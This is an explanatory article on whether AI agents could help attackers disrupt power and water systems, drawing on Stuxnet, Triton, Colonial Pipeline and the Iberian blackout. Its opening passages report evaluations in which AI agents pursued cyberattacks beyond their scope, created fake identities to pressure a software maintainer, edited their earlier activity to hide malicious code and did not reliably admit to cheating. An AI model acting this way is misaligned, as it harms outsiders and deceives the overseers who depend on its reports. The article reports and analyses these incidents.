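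In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models tended to dismiss evidence that would have required them to stop, and pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

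In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after they wrote, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

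The most serious incident at AISI involved real people. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

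Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents went out of scope in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with the other five models. These proportions do not reliably estimate how often the models would do this again, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

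Critics questioned whether such incidents show "rogue" AI, since the evaluators had given the models a goal that could well involve hacking. Based on prompts that AISI had released, Bruce Schneier thought the actions in its test clearly went beyond the assignment (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The critics are right that the set-up did little to rule out attacks on outsiders. But nobody ordered those attacks, and a vague instruction from a criminal could have the same result.

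Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Attackers give their agents that instruction, and they often work in conditions much like those of the tests, with open internet access, weak or missing safeguards and loosely worded goals. They are also less likely than AISI to have a security team watching their agents.

Even attackers who set clear limits may not find out that an agent has broken them. In a separate set of hacking tests, AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder reports that the five models tried to do so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and CyberScoop reports that they did not reliably admit it when asked. A good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, since Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest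 rate of the five, yet Mythos 5, a later model in the same series, accounted for most of the out-of-scope actions in July.

### Accidental outages

Neither Anthropic nor AISI mentions a utility among the organisations affected, but an agent could cause an outage at one without anyone intending it. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to collect customer records from a water company, and the agent might restart a server that was in its way without recognising that operators needed it to monitor the pumps. In a laboratory, Claude Opus 4.6 made a controller unusable while trying to improve its attack code.

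Human attackers can make the same kind of mistake, as DarkSide's partners probably did at Colonial Pipeline. An AI agent may understand a plant better than an ordinary data thief, and so avoid some accidents. But it acts faster, often with nobody checking each step.

The accident that Nakasone described to Axios would come from a state losing control of its agent. A group like Volt Typhoon has good reason to avoid such an accident, because it would reveal the group's presence and could waste years of preparation.

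The risk of an accidental outage grows with the number of networks in which a state uses agents. Suppose that an agent inside a utility has a 0.1% chance each month of causing an outage by mistake. A state with agents in five utilities would have about a 6% chance of at least one accident in a year, while a state with agents in 200 would have about a 91% chance. The monthly risk is invented, and the calculation assumes that accidents are independent. A careful state could lower the risk by using agents only in office networks and leaving industrial equipment to people, but it would lose some of the advantage of using agents.

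The victim's government might not be able to tell an accident from an attack. To explain that its agent had acted by mistake, the state responsible would first have to admit that it had put the agent there. Experts interviewed by Axios tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate major attack, partly because states fear American retaliation. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, was concerned about AI systems that both carry out attacks and detect them. Leaders might trust such systems' output too much when deciding whether to strike back.

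## Why does breaking into a network not always stop power or water?

Volt Typhoon spent years inside US utilities, and the Monterrey intruder compromised a water company's office network, yet no customer is known to have lost power or water. To interrupt service, an attacker has to know what to change at a particular plant. The change then has to get past safety devices that work separately from the main controls, and past staff who may notice and undo it. Even if the equipment stops, a full town water tank or other power stations may keep customers supplied.

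These obstacles are high for someone who wants to destroy machinery at a large plant and much lower for someone who only wants to switch off a small town's pump.

### What keeps the supply going

Suppose an attacker stops the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The tank holds 2 million litres and the town uses 100,000 litres an hour (both numbers are invented). If the tank is full, the taps keep running for 20 hours, which gives staff time to drive to the pumping station and start the pumps by hand. If an AI agent stops the pumps in a second and a person would have taken an hour, the taps run dry only an hour sooner. If the tank is only a fifth full, staff have four hours. Some small systems pump straight into the pipes with hardly any storage, so pressure falls soon after a pump stops.

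Power grids store little electricity, so supply must match demand from second to second. They rely on spare capacity, and operators normally plan for the sudden loss of a large power station or line. The four-day shutdown of a British power plant in 2026 did not affect the country's wider power supply, according to a Telegraph report that Axios quotes.

Safety devices protect people and machinery if the main controls fail. A relief valve, for example, opens when pressure gets too high, whatever commands the controller sends to the rest of the plant. Some of these devices are purely mechanical, so no hacker can reach them over a network, but others are computers.

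Staff can often run equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015, but first they have to realise that something is wrong. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant initially suspected a contractor's mistake. In attacks on US water systems, hackers falsified the readings on operators' screens.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, is the best-studied attack on industrial machinery. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay calls it the first network attack known to cause physical damage across international borders.

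The attackers worked on Stuxnet for years. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, explains that it contained two separate attacks on the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The first was about ten times as complex as the second and much stealthier. The second came years later, and investigators discovered it fairly quickly. Ralph Langner, an industrial security specialist who spent three years analysing the malware, found that it was aimed at one specific target.

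Spying probably cost the Stuxnet attackers more than programming did. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University compared the costs to both sides in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The attackers, whom she identifies as the United States and Israel, needed details such as how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies, who are expensive and take great risks. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

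Lindsay also concluded that turning network access into a working attack is so complicated that attacking is harder, and defending more feasible, than people generally assume. He and Slayton wrote before AI models could do much of an attacker's work, but their argument is mostly about information that was never on a computer, which even a better model couldn't read. Their argument would be weaker today if plants now keep more of this information in digital form.

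Stuxnet also had an unusually difficult goal: damaging machines secretly over a long period. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed and only wants a temporary shutdown needs to know far less. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, disputes that similar attacks require a state's resources, and Schneier notes that Stuxnet gave later attackers a useful blueprint. A blueprint saves design work, but an attacker would still have to learn how the next plant operates.

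### Triton

In 2017, intruders got into the safety system of a refinery outside the United States. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022). It summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, so it contains allegations that no court has tested.

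According to the indictment, the programmer and others hacked the refinery between May and September 2017 and installed the Triton malware on its safety system. They designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, Triton twice caused a fault, and each time the safety system automatically shut the refinery down.

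The attackers therefore failed to cause lasting damage but stopped production. Safety systems often protect people and machinery by stopping the process, so an attack that destroys nothing can still interrupt a service. A power or water company could face the same trade-off between safety and uninterrupted service.

The group then spent several months in 2018 researching similar refineries in the United States and tried to break into the company that owned them, but failed. The group could have used what it had learned about safety systems there only if it had gotten in.

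AI might help a future attacker avoid such a fault, but probably only if the attacker had similar equipment to test on. Triton's designers still made the mistake, even though they may well have had such equipment, given how far their malware got.

### When simple tampering is enough

Slayton argues that attackers seem to have an advantage in cyberspace mostly because they tend to have simpler goals than defenders and because many organisations manage their defences badly. Both were true of many of the US water systems that attackers disrupted in 2026. The controllers were exposed to the internet, and the attackers could change the water pressure without destroying anything.

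The utilities' caution added to the disruption. Axios reports that some of the boil-water notices were only precautions. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that hostile states are drawn to infrastructure because small disruptions can have highly visible consequences.

Tampering at this level requires little of the knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can also tolerate an AI model's mistakes.

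### Colonial Pipeline

Sometimes the hacked company shuts down its own service. Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and in May 2021 the DarkSide gang's ransomware hit its office computers. Chief executive Joseph Blount told Congress that an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 on a Friday morning (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55, and all 5,500 miles of it had stopped by 6:10.

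Blount said Colonial did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and wanted to keep it out of the computers that run the pipeline. S&P Global reported a few days after the shutdown that the exact reason for it was still unclear, although a White House official had also said Colonial acted partly to protect its operational networks. The attackers did not need to understand pumps or valves, because uncertainty about what they had reached was enough to cause the shutdown.

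Colonial stopped the pipeline in 15 minutes but took more than five days to begin returning all of it to service. It checked its systems for malware and ran some local lines manually. Employees drove over 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline and collected readings by hand while they could not view the control system. Meanwhile, panic buying by motorists emptied many filling stations.

Colonial could have relied more on manual operation if enough of its workers had known how. Blount told senators that many of the older workers who had those skills had been retiring, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021). Executives decided it would be faster to pay the $4.4 million ransom and restart with computerised controls. The US pipeline regulator later proposed nearly $1 million in fines, alleging among other things that the company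 had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, MeriTalk reports. Colonial replied that it had restarted safely within five days and had run parts of the system by hand before then, according to Utility Dive.

An AI agent that spread through a company's office network in minutes could create the same uncertainty. If managers cannot tell whether the agent has crossed into the control network, they may stop the service to be safe.

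### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years. More than 75 people worked on what the Spanish energy minister, Sara Aagesen, called the country's largest ever cybersecurity investigation. They found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to the Government of Spain (2025), but they did find security weaknesses that could expose the system in future.

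The blackout matters here because it was so fast. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the failure second by second. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to prevent damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

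| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 9:00 | Voltage is unstable but within the permitted limits |
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Unusual swings on the grid; operators calm them, but the measures raise the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
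| 12:33:30 | The system collapses |

The grid collapsed 33 seconds after the first of these disconnections. Spain's operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually. At 12:32 about 58% of its capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. They had also called on another power station, but it needed an hour and a half to start. Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineering professor at the University of León, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026) that manual switching could not keep up with events this fast.

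Automatic defences also failed. Software in both countries cut off some customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation but could not correct excessive voltage. ENTSO-E recommends updating these defences to handle rapid voltage changes. The case for automation is therefore strong on a grid, even though automatic containment could do harm in a control room.

Like the refinery's safety system, the generators' protective equipment was meant to prevent damage but could also stop operations. When many generators disconnected at once, the whole grid went down. Aagesen said that some disconnections were within the authorised limits, while others appeared improper.

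An attacker might start a similar chain reaction without controlling most of a grid, but it would be hard to plan. The panel found that several problems had combined, and 49 experts with access to grid operators' data took almost 11 months to publish their final explanation. An attacker would have had to predict a failure that the grid's own engineers had not foreseen. The same losses might have caused no blackout on a grid with more room for error, such as Poland's in December 2025.

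People also had more than the last 33 seconds to act. The evening before, one of ten power stations scheduled to help control the voltage reported that it would be unavailable, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. Aagesen said earlier action could have prevented the collapse. Once the collapse began, an attacker's speed would have made little difference, because the grid was already failing faster than anyone could respond.

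### Which obstacles could AI shrink?

BlueDot Impact argues that AI shortens a full operation from years to months and leaves operators only minutes to decide what to do. This claim is most plausible for the parts of an attack that consist of reading, planning and writing code.

| Obstacle | What AI could speed up | What AI cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | Reading stolen drawings, manuals and control programs | Finding out things that nobody wrote down |
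| Safety devices | Studying how they work and planning around them | Reaching devices that are purely mechanical |
| Staff | Making false readings more convincing | Stopping someone from checking a gauge on the tank |
| Stored water | Choosing a time when the tank is low | Making the tank empty faster than the town uses water |
| Spare grid capacity | Analysing which losses would matter most | Removing the capacity without reaching enough sites |
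| Manual control | Little | Preventing trained staff from running equipment by hand |

Cunningham told Axios that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, but infrastructure companies still face the same problems they have had for years, such as exposed equipment and systems they can't simply switch off. Those problems are mostly within utilities' control. A utility that keeps its tanks full and its staff trained to run equipment manually is harder to disrupt, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

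Defenders could also use AI to look for combinations of faults like those in Spain before they occur, and they have more complete data about their own grid than an attacker is likely to steal. But they would have to act on the results, and changing equipment or rules takes longer than running a simulation.

Having to replace physical equipment also slows recovery. A computer can restore a deleted control program from a backup in minutes, but a destroyed transformer needs a replacement. EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* reports that in mid-2025, US buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years (pv magazine, 2026). According to POWER, some brokers think the shortage stems more from how utilities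 buy transformers than from a real lack of them.

These waiting times are for newly ordered transformers, so a utility with a suitable spare could recover much sooner. They matter only if an attacker manages to destroy a transformer.

### Repairing many sites at once

Utilities recover from most failures with outside help, which is harder to get if their neighbours are also dealing with failures. After the Iberian blackout, Spain could restart its grid partly with power from France because the rest of Europe's grid was unaffected. The eastern link with France was live again about an hour after the collapse.

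Portugal had more difficulty. Two of its power stations could start without outside electricity, but they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed, according to ENTSO-E (2025). A reconnected line from Spain then sped up the work. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain around 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). If an attack had also blacked out France, both countries would have had to depend much more on their own power stations. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the units designed for such a restart failed.

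Repair crews are also limited, so attacking many utilities at once can cause longer outages than attacking them one at a time. Suppose a region has six specialist crews, each of which can restore one water utility a day, and every utility has enough stored water for 20 hours. If attackers disable one utility a day for 30 days, a crew restores each one in 24 hours, and its customers go without water for four hours. If attackers disable all 30 on the same day, the crews need five days to restore them all. The average outage is 52 hours, and the last customers go without water for 100 hours.

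The number of attacks and the amount of repair work are the same in both cases, but the average customer is without water 13 times as long with a five-day wait as with a one-day wait, because stored water covers most of the shorter wait and very little of the longer one. The numbers are invented and don't account for tankers, bottled water or utilities that can fix their own controllers. The risk is still plausible, since attackers disrupted many of Minnesota's water systems within two days in July.

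Manual operation also gets harder the longer it lasts. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. A utility with six stations would need about 25 people. Staff can work extra shifts for a few days, or drive between stations if the tanks are large, but a small utility could not keep this up for weeks. It might normally borrow workers from the next town, but that town would have none to spare if it had been attacked too.

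Leon Panetta, the former US defence secretary, told Axios that attackers might disable backup systems as well as the power, to prevent a quick recovery. Other former officials thought that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one if they led to unprecedented losses of data or company shutdowns. Axios does not estimate how likely these scenarios are or how much damage they would cause.

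### Why the lack of a disaster proves little

No known cyberattack has caused a long, widespread loss of power or water. The obstacles may be too great, or attackers capable of causing one may have chosen not to.

A government that could be identified and punished has a reason to wait before causing damage, as Paul Nakasone's point about American retaliation suggests. The Justice Department announcement that covers Triton also describes a separate indictment of three officers in Russia's Federal Security Service. It alleges that between 2012 and 2017 they and others broke into the networks of energy companies around the world, including the business network of a company that runs a nuclear power plant in Kansas. The department said this access gave Russia the ability to disrupt such systems "at a future time of its choosing", but the announcement mentions no outage from the campaign.

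Lindsay argues that cyberattacks appeal to states most when deterrence is working. On this view, a government uses them to hurt an opponent without starting a war, so it also has a reason to limit the damage. If so, both the obstacles and the fear of retaliation help explain why attacks so far have been small.

Failed attacks are better evidence of the technical difficulty than attacks that never happened. Triton's operators and the 2016 Kyiv attackers tried to defeat protective equipment and failed, whereas we can infer almost nothing from Volt Typhoon's inactivity about what it could have done. But both failures came before capable AI models, so they are weak evidence of what similar teams could do now.

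Motives can also change faster than technology. The war with Iran, for example, may have changed the motives of the hackers who attacked US water systems. Slayton similarly notes that physical sabotage is expensive, but a determined opponent may think the result is worth the expense. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was certain, perhaps within one year or five. He thought Russia might be responsible because it was "more desperate" than China.

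AI could weaken deterrence even if it doesn't make the best attackers any better. Panetta said part of the danger is that nobody can control who has access to AI tools, which he thinks will be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". A government has cities, armed forces and an economy that an opponent can threaten, but a small group that hides its location or doesn't care about surviving has much less to lose.

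Such a group would still have to overcome the physical obstacles. Renting an AI agent would be much easier than building a copy of a refinery to practise on or placing a spy among the engineers. Cheaper tools would therefore probably help the group first against small utilities with exposed controllers and little stored water, where it needs neither a replica nor a spy.
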